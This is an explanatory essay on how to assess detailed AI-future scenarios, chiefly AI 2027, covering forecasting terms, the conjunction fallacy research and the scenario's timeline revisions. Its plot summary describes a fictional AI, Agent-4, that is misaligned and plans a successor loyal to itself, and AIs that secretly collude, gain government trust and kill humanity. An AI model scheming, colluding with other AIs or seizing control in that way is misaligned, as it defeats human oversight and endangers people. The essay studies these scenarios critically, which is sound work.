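# How to judge whether a detailed scenario for AI's future is credible, and where such scenarios typically fail

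## What is a detailed AI scenario, and what is it for?

A detailed AI scenario describes one possible future as a chain of causes and effects. For example, a company builds a certain system in a certain month, a government reacts, and the next events follow from both. Researchers, think tanks and government offices write these scenarios to think through the arrival of much more capable AI before it happens. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed, appeared on April 3, 2025, and runs from mid-2025 past 2030, much of it month by month.

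The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing his degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable.

### What happens in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents whichever firm leads the field. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are useful but unreliable. OpenBrain focuses on building systems that speed up AI research. China, short of advanced chips, starts to bring its AI researchers into one national effort in 2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2.

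In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI that does the company's coding work far faster and more cheaply than its human engineers, and runs 200,000 copies of it. An intelligence explosion follows, which is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each system helps to build a better one, which then does the research faster. In early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. That multiple rises to three in January 2027, four in March and about fifty in September. In July the company announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

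The September system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than the ones its makers tried to give it, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Safety researchers find signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. China is two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

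The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4's successor wins the American government's trust, the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal, and in mid-2030 the AI they design together kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against carrying on. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds from a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. In April 2028 OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and this AI does what the committee wants. Most people end up rich and safe, under the control of a very small group.

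The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, accompanied the narrative with several research supplements. These cover its reasoning on when AI will automate research, how fast progress will go after that, what goals AI systems might have and how well companies can guard their models. Another supplement estimates the supply of computing power. The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next until it reached an end, then scrapped the draft and began again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

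### A best guess, told as a story

AI 2027 is a predictive scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they are not recommending anything in it. Readers need a few forecasting terms to see how much is claimed in such a scenario.

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability attached, which can be scored against later events. About one in five of the events that a good forecaster rates at 20% should happen. For questions about dates, forecasters often give a median year, with equal probability before and after it. The modal year, the single most likely one, can be quite different. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The modal year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. This distinction matters for AI 2027, whose title makes it easy to miss. A note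 added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the scenario's modal year at publication and that the medians were somewhat later.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, points out that the largest questions about AI have no base rate, because humanity has never been through a transition to advanced AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues more or less concede this, calling their task impossible and comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They consider their scenario much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends, than after that. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, but they think this could plausibly happen up to five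 times slower or faster.

The slowdown ending fits the predictive label less well than the rest of the document. The authors say they wrote the race ending first, with no particular destination in mind, and then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending is still not a recommendation, but because they wrote it towards a hoped-for result, it is weaker evidence of what they expect.

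A detailed AI scenario is harder to score than a table of probabilities. AI 2027 argues that scenarios are still worth writing because claims about AI's future are usually too vague to be useful, and writing out the whole sequence of events made its writers notice questions they would otherwise have missed. For example, someone who claims that a company would halt a dangerous system has to decide, when writing the scene, who sees the evidence, who has a vote, what the voters lose by stopping, and how close the nearest rival is. AI 2027 answers all of these questions for October 2027, and a reader can dispute each answer separately.

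Concrete assumptions are also easier to correct than vague ones. *AI 2027* asked for rival scenarios and planned prizes for the best ones, and some of the corrections have come from the AI Futures Project itself. The original scenario gave OpenBrain a comfortable lead, but by the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be close to the lead. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore works through a version with two strong competitors only one month behind.

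The third benefit the authors claim is that people can check years later who was right. In a side note, for example, they predict that agents in mid-2025 will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled non-expert scores about 70%. But Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they are not at all confident about the type of contract OpenBrain signs with the Department of Defense, and that they picked one to be concrete. The 6–4 votes look like another illustrative detail. It would be unfair to count every such detail as a failed prediction, but it would be evasive for an author to call every missed number an illustration afterwards. Authors can avoid both problems by marking in advance which details they mean as forecasts, as these authors do in some of their notes.

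### Sets of several futures

An exploratory set of scenarios describes several plausible futures, without trying to pick the most likely one, so that decision-makers can test a policy against each. This practice is known as scenario planning. Convergence Analysis sees it as a complement to forecasting, partly because it helps identify which questions are worth forecasting.

In January 2024, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which describes five futures and states that scenarios are never predictions. The team began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them under five headings: how capable AI is, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each heading they wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They removed combinations whose outcomes made no sense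 together and kept 13. An expert vote then helped them choose the final five. More than 70 experts took part at some stage.

The finished scenarios are less binary than the method, because GO-Science scores each one from 1 (low) to 5 (high) under every heading. A high score for access means many people can get the models and run them themselves.

| Scenario | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
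|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source models cause harm through misuse and accidents | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Firms automate jobs with capable narrow systems; the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some built for malicious use | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very general systems spread through the economy, perhaps too general to evaluate fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
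| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science left new UK government policy out of all five scenarios so officials could add their own policies and see what changed. It also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need policy intervention.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a related method to build its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent. The team turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The nine questions allow 512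 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an all-out US–China AI race in a world where AI cannot automate AI research, and sorted the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts, none from industry, then commented on the drafts.

The result has five groups with two endings each. In Plateau, progress stalls, and the group ends in A Bright Winter or, after a wave of cyber incidents, Decentralised Mayhem. In Big AI, progress is steady and moderate, and leads to The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail. In Diplomacy, a major AI accident slows development, which ends in Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause. Arms Race ends in Hot War or Multipolar World, a lasting rivalry. In Take-off, the group closest to AI 2027, AI research becomes fully automated, and the endings are The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control.

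CFG considered assigning likelihoods to these endings and decided against it. Two of the ten endings involve a take-off, but that does not make a take-off 20% likely, because the team chose storylines partly for their relevance to policy. It dropped the case in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and says it did so for reasons other than likelihood. Some selection is unavoidable. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 factors yielded 15,116,544 combinations, which the researchers reduced to four scenarios with the help of an expert survey. Because so much is left out, how scenarios were chosen deserves as much scrutiny as their content.

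CFG's set is not fully independent of AI 2027 either. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its 20 experts, and CFG typically used AI 2027's estimates of available computing power as the upper limit for its own. When the two projects agree on such points, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

### How the kind of document decides the test

A third kind, the prescriptive scenario, describes what its authors think should happen. One example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends an international deal with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

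These documents make different claims and so fail in different ways. A predictive scenario should be judged by whether events happen roughly as described and roughly when it says they will. No long chain of specific events will come true exactly, so one miss is weak evidence against the scenario. It matters more whether the stated probabilities match how often such claims come true, which forecasters call calibration, and whether the critical assumptions hold, meaning those whose failure would change the scenario's main conclusion. In AI 2027, a different Department of Defense contract would change little, but if AI systems speed up AI research only slightly, superintelligence doesn't arrive by the end of 2027 and neither of the scenario's two endings can follow.

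An exploratory set should not be judged on accuracy. Fast progress does not refute AI Disappoints, because GO-Science never claimed that AI would disappoint. The set would fail if the real 2030 fell far outside all five futures, or if every policy that officials tested had the same result in all five, since they would then learn nothing. In the table, capability scores range from 1 to 5, but global cooperation never scores above 3, so the set is of little help to an official who wants to know how a British policy would fare under a working international agreement. CFG's Diplomacy group would be more useful for that.

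The useful objections to a plan are that the actors could not carry it out, that they would have no reason to keep to it, or that it would not bring the promised benefit even if they did. Pointing out that governments will probably not adopt the plan does not refute it, since its authors may agree and be writing to change that.

Some documents need more than one of these tests. The AI Futures Project draws general lessons from AI 2027, including that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. That claim is meant to hold even in futures with no OpenBrain and no stolen Agent-2, so the storyline could not establish it even if every event came true. Testing the claim requires a range of scenarios, as in an exploratory set, and a search for paths on which the race ends some other way.

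## Why does a detailed story seem more likely than it is?

Each event a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true, or at best equally likely. But added events can make the story easier to believe, because they explain one another. Psychologists have studied this conflict since the 1970s, and their results matter for any scenario with dozens of dated events, such as AI 2027.

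### The conjunction rule

The probability that two events A and B both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). This conjunction rule holds because every future that contains both A and B also contains A, and other futures may contain A without B.

One claim is that an American company has a superhuman coder in March 2027. A second claim adds that Chinese spies steal the company's model in February. The second makes a better story, since the theft gives the company a reason to hurry. But it can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the theft and the superhuman coder.

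In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow this rule. They described a woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The researchers asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% of the students chose the second. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule. The error therefore came from how well feminism fitted the original description. The researchers called this habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches an existing picture the representativeness heuristic.

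Training helped only partly. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the mistake. Doctors did worse on medical cases, making it 91% of the time on average across five cases. In one, the patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath but not partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as more probable than partial paralysis.

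A motive or a cause can have the same effect as a personality. In another of their experiments, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely the police were to find various things. Among students whose list included "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it above drug addiction. Among students whose list said he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked that above drug addiction, although he could have killed an employee for many other reasons.

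The experiment closest to scenario writing used 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension, more than three times as high. (Both are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

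No forecaster saw both versions, so the contradiction is between the two groups' answers. The experiment still applies to readers of a scenario, because they also see the detailed version, and usually nobody asks them about the bare outcome first.

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make this mistake in everyday life. They also point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though it is less likely to be right. Adding detail to a scenario likewise makes it less likely to be right but may make it more useful.

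In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply these findings to fictional scenarios about AI and security. They expect more detailed and vivid scenarios to seem more likely. They also warn that frightening scenarios can lead people to ignore probability, and that officials who plan around a single scenario may never revise their first estimate of how likely it is.

### How people judge a chain of events

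People can accept a good story in place of an estimate. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed in *The Simulation Heuristic* that people often judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine it coming about from the present.

To study how people do this imagining, they told students about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car at a crossing, and asked them to complete his relatives' thought, "If only...". When Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, 33 answers changed the route. When he had taken his usual route but left work early, only 8 did, and 16 changed the time he left. Nobody wrote that he could have reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner, though this would have saved him. People mostly changed the story by putting something back to normal, and rarely added anything unlikely.

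If scenario writers imagine the future in the same way, they will tend to move from one reasonable step to the next and leave out the surprises. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that readers won't object, because a scenario's plausibility seems to depend much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. A story with ten reasonable steps would then seem about as plausible as one with three, even though it has seven more places to go wrong. They based this on informal observation and said research was lacking, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the Linda result.

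They expected two further biases. One is a preference for dramatic turning points over gradual change. Montgomery and Nelson take a possible example from the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher. At RAND, an American research organisation, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960, although such an attack was very unlikely. RAND's analysts may have had other reasons to study the worst case. In AI 2027, the turning points are a theft, a leaked memo and a committee vote, and a reader should ask whether gradual changes could have mattered more.

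The other bias favours outcomes with one plausible story behind them over outcomes that could come about in many ways, each unlikely. A plan can usually fail in many such ways. If it faces twenty independent problems, each with a 5% chance of ruining it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, even though none of the twenty would make a convincing story of failure.

### Splitting an outcome into parts

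People also judge an outcome more likely when someone lists the different ways it could happen. Psychologists call this unpacking, and unpacking the alternatives makes the outcome seem less likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offer a general explanation: people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

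Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a major AI disaster in the next ten years. The same person, asked separately about disasters through cyberattacks, biological weapons, war and anything else, might answer 5%, 4%, 4% and 3%. Those answers add up to 16%, although they cover the same disasters. But a list of far-fetched examples can make an outcome seem less likely.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar among experts when he tested scenario exercises for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Consultants claim that scenario planning makes clients less overconfident (Econlib, 2006).

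*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary by Collins, describes a test in which experts estimated whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then had them rate many separate scenarios that combined separatist election results, the referendum, economic downturns and the level of hostility. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. In the rest of his research, foxes had been better forecasters than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

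The usual remedy is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to 100%. But the foxes' rescaled answers tended not to match their original ones, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. For example, a fox might start with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it doesn't. After branching, the break-up stories might total 90% and the others 119%. Scaling reduces these to 43% and 57%, so the chance of a break-up has more than doubled even though the fox has learned nothing new about Canada.

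Considering other possibilities is therefore not enough protection, and it may even make the problem worse. CFG assigned no probabilities to its ten endings, so it had no total to check. Anyone who wants to assign them should first write down a probability for the broad outcome, such as a take-off, and then check that the probabilities of the separate endings don't add up to more than that.

### Does the effect depend on the wording?

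Some psychologists think the Linda result comes more from the question than from people's reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's own work. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. When other students were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Counting people seems to make it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

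Gerd Gigerenzer argued more broadly that frequencies can reduce or even remove such errors. Ralph Hertwig added an objection about the word "and", which in "we invited friends and colleagues" covers people who are only friends and people who are only colleagues. Some participants might have read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way, which would make it sensible to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. In Hertwig's experiment in Munich, students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda belonged to a group. They gave 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

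Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), reports three experiments. In all three, each student estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions below. In two of the experiments students also judged unrelated groups, such as high school teachers, and in the third they ranked all the groups before giving numbers.

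| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one unrelated group | Experiment 2: no unrelated groups | Experiment 3: five unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not asked |

Each side got a result it had not expected. Frequencies alone did not remove the effect, and neither did the clearer wording "and are" in the first and third experiments. But in the second experiment, where students judged only one group, the effect disappeared with both of the clearer phrases. A parallel story about a man called James produced no effect in the first experiment. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people overcome the habit under some conditions. Both concluded that comparison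 with other groups makes the error more likely, though they disagreed about why.

In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The effect appeared again for Linda but not for James, and the Linda results did not support the ambiguity explanation.

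So the effect is real but not universal, and the wording of a question can strengthen or weaken it. A reader of scenarios can use this by imagining 100 futures that start from today. How many have a superhuman coder by the end of 2027? In how many of those do spies also steal the model? In how many of those does a committee then vote on whether to stop? Each answer can be no larger than the one before. This doesn't make the first number accurate, since nobody has tested 100 real futures, but it stops the later numbers from growing.

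### When multiplying the steps goes wrong

The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps if the steps are independent, which means that one step happening doesn't change the chance of another. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A story can therefore be more likely to fail than to come true even when every step is very likely.

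But the steps in a story about technology are rarely independent. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a "fast world", where AI is easy to improve, or a "slow world", where it isn't. Each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow world. Taken alone, each step has a probability of 57.5%, the average of the two. Multiplying the ten probabilities together gives 0.4%.

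The correct calculation treats the two worlds separately:

- In the fast world, all ten steps happen with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Half of that is 30%.
- In the slow world, all ten happen with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, which adds almost nothing.

The true answer is therefore about 30%, roughly 75 times the first result. The first calculation went wrong because it ignored how each step changes the odds of the next. The first step has a 57.5% chance. If it happens, the world is probably fast, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If the second step happens too, the third has a 92% chance. Multiplication works when each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

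The result still depends heavily on the assumed chance of a fast world. If that chance is 10% instead of 50%, the chance that all ten steps happen drops to 6%. Two people who argue about the eighth step may actually disagree about whether they are in a fast world.

Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, made a well-known forecast with this problem in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, or about a 2% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination in 2016.

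One win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the estimate was weak because it kept the chance at 50% for every stage. A candidate who survives close scrutiny and then does well in the first primaries has shown that his support is solid, so his chances at the later stages should rise. If they had risen from 50% to, say, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the result would have been 14%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster accounts for success at the early stages when judging the later ones.

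### Marcus's argument against AI 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, used the conjunction argument against AI 2027 soon after the scenario appeared. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he says it reminds him of the Linda problem and calls it a work of fiction that persuades through its storytelling. He still respects the authors' expertise and shares their wish to get people to act on AI risk.

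Marcus's calculation concerns the race ending, in which humanity is gone by 2035 and bioengineered human-like creatures sit in office-like rooms, approving of whatever the AI does. He supposes that this outcome needs eight conditions and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. For simplicity, he assumes the conditions are independent, so the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance of this future within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero".

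Marcus is right that the exact story is very improbable. The conjunction rule shows this without any multiplication, because if one necessary condition has a 5% chance, the whole story has at most a 5% chance. But his figure of 1 in 26 billion depends entirely on the assumption that the conditions are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a fast world, and that each of the eight conditions is 90% likely in that world and about 0.5% likely otherwise. Each condition still has a 5% chance overall, as he assumed, but the chance of all eight is about 2%, which is more than 500 million times his figure.

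Marcus's own essay gives a reason to doubt that the scenario's steps are independent. He writes that everything later in the scenario depends on AI agents becoming great at AI research by the end of 2025, and that if they are late, everything else moves back. If so, the later technical steps must be more likely when the agents arrive on time. Other conditions are less closely connected to technical progress. AI that is very good at research would not necessarily want to harm anyone, and Marcus points out that AI systems might never develop the drives the story requires. His scepticism is more convincing here, because fast technical progress alone doesn't determine whether AI would develop those drives.

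A more important problem is that the argument addresses the exact story, while many readers care about the thesis behind it. That thesis is roughly that companies could soon automate AI research, build superintelligence with the wrong goals and lose control of it. It doesn't require the human-like creatures. It also doesn't require "neuralese", the scenario's name for AI reasoning in a form people can't read, because a different technique could have the same effect. A delay of several years would make the dates wrong without refuting the thesis, and Marcus himself says he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years.

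There may be many routes to the same outcome. If there were forty mutually exclusive routes, each with a 0.5% chance, the outcome would have a 20% chance. Showing that any one of the forty stories was almost certainly false would then barely change the chance of the outcome. If Kahneman and Tversky were right, people also tend to underestimate the chance of events that can happen in many unlikely ways.

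But "there are many other routes" can also become an excuse. An author who uses this defence should name some of the routes and check that they don't all depend on the same doubtful step. For the thesis of AI 2027, every route requires AI to take over much of AI research. Suppose a reader gives that a 40% chance, then a 25% chance that the resulting systems have dangerous goals that nobody corrects, and then a 50% chance that people lose control. The thesis then has a 5% chance, however many routes there are. The reader should also list ways the process could stop, such as a chip shortage, a technical plateau or government intervention, because listing only routes to disaster will push the estimate up.

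Marcus makes a better-targeted objection using the scenario's research supplement on timing. He notes that only one of its three forecasts gives at least a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027. According to the other two, any version of the story that needs a superhuman coder by then is more likely to be wrong than right, whatever happens afterwards.

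## How should a scenario state its uncertainty?

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the AI 2027 supplement that Marcus used against the scenario, states much more uncertainty than the story does. It estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and some point after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033, with a range from 2027 to after 2050.

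A scenario should give at least a probability or range for each main claim. It should also state what the claim depends on, which assumptions are critical, what would change the estimate, and when the claim was revised.

The supplement states at the top that its dates assume no large-scale catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves. A reader who expects a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, should therefore expect later dates.

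Authors can find their critical assumptions with a sensitivity test, which changes one input of a model to see how much the result changes. The AI Futures Project said that by far the most important input for the speed of progress after AI has automated coding is how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo set this input at 3.0 and Lifland set it at 2.1. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the step from automated coding to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

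A scenario should also say whether a date comes straight from a model or reflects the forecaster's overall view. The supplement's two models gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028, but he chose 2030 because the models might be wrong or incomplete. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* similarly warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

### Why the most likely year can come long before the median

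The following invented forecast gives the probability that a milestone arrives in each period.

| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 12% | 35% |
| 2029 | 9% | 44% |
| 2030 | 7% | 51% |
| 2031 | 5% | 56% |
| 2032 | 4% | 60% |
| 2033–2040 | 18% | 78% |
| After 2040 or never | 22% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The distribution is right-skewed because the milestone can't arrive in the past but could come very late or never.

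This forecast could accurately be described as "most likely in 2027", even though the forecaster sees a 77% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is also incomplete. If the chance of "after 2040 or never" fell from 22% to 10% and the chance of 2033–2040 rose by the same amount, neither the most likely year nor the median would change. Authors should therefore also give an early and a late date, such as the dates by which the milestone has a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving.

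### What the year in AI 2027's title meant

Scott Alexander explained the choice of year in *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team expected slower progress in about four cases out of five.

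In the scenario's introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their "best guess". The two descriptions are compatible, as the invented forecast shows, but few readers would work this out from the words "best guess" and a year in the title. The note about the modal year was added on November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### The revisions since April 2025

The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates several times. The table lists its two main forecasters' median dates. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

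| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: automated coder | Lifland: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early to mid-2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |

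The December figures came with a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 31, 2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The group attributes more of this change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. For example, the old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

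The December post also gives probabilities for early and late outcomes, along with medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance that AI progress would become extremely fast by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

On April 2, 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies mainly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months, and Lifland 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought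 an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

On August 16, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become slightly earlier. They had added two ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guess was that programmers were twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028.

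Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked inputs that fitted their existing views. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. That felt too confident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

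### Was the scenario "delayed"?

After the December revision, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several other outlets published similar stories. In January, the AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027, compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different type, or presented Lifland's settings of the model as Kokotajlo's view.

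The objection matters because comparing a mode with a median exaggerates the delay here. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing the modal year, 2027, with the new median adds another year. But the newspapers were right that the dates had moved later, and the AI Futures Project admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project contacted the publications, and the only one that answered denied any error.

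A delay in the forecast was still being reported after the forecast had moved earlier again. An article in the Observer (2026) that cites data up to April 2026 reports that the authors had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032. That range matches their December medians for an automated coder, an easier milestone than AGI, and they moved both medians earlier at the start of April.

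### When does a revision show learning?

A forecast can move later just because time passes, even if the forecaster made no mistake. Suppose 2027 ends and the milestone in the invented forecast has not arrived. The forecaster removes the 23% for 2026 and 2027 and scales the remaining 77% up to 100%, which moves the median from 2030 to 2033. The uncertainty may also grow. The AI Futures Project expects its own uncertainty to grow if its dates move later, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

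This could excuse endless postponement, but tracking a forecaster's probability for a fixed date gives a stricter test. In the invented forecast, the milestone has a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it arrives by the end of 2027, which has a 23% chance, that probability rises to 100%. If it does not, the probability falls to 28/77, or about 36%. The weighted average is 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 36%, or 51% again. A consistent forecaster therefore can't expect the probability to fall on average. One fall is normal, but a group that lowers its probability for the same date every year probably started too high.

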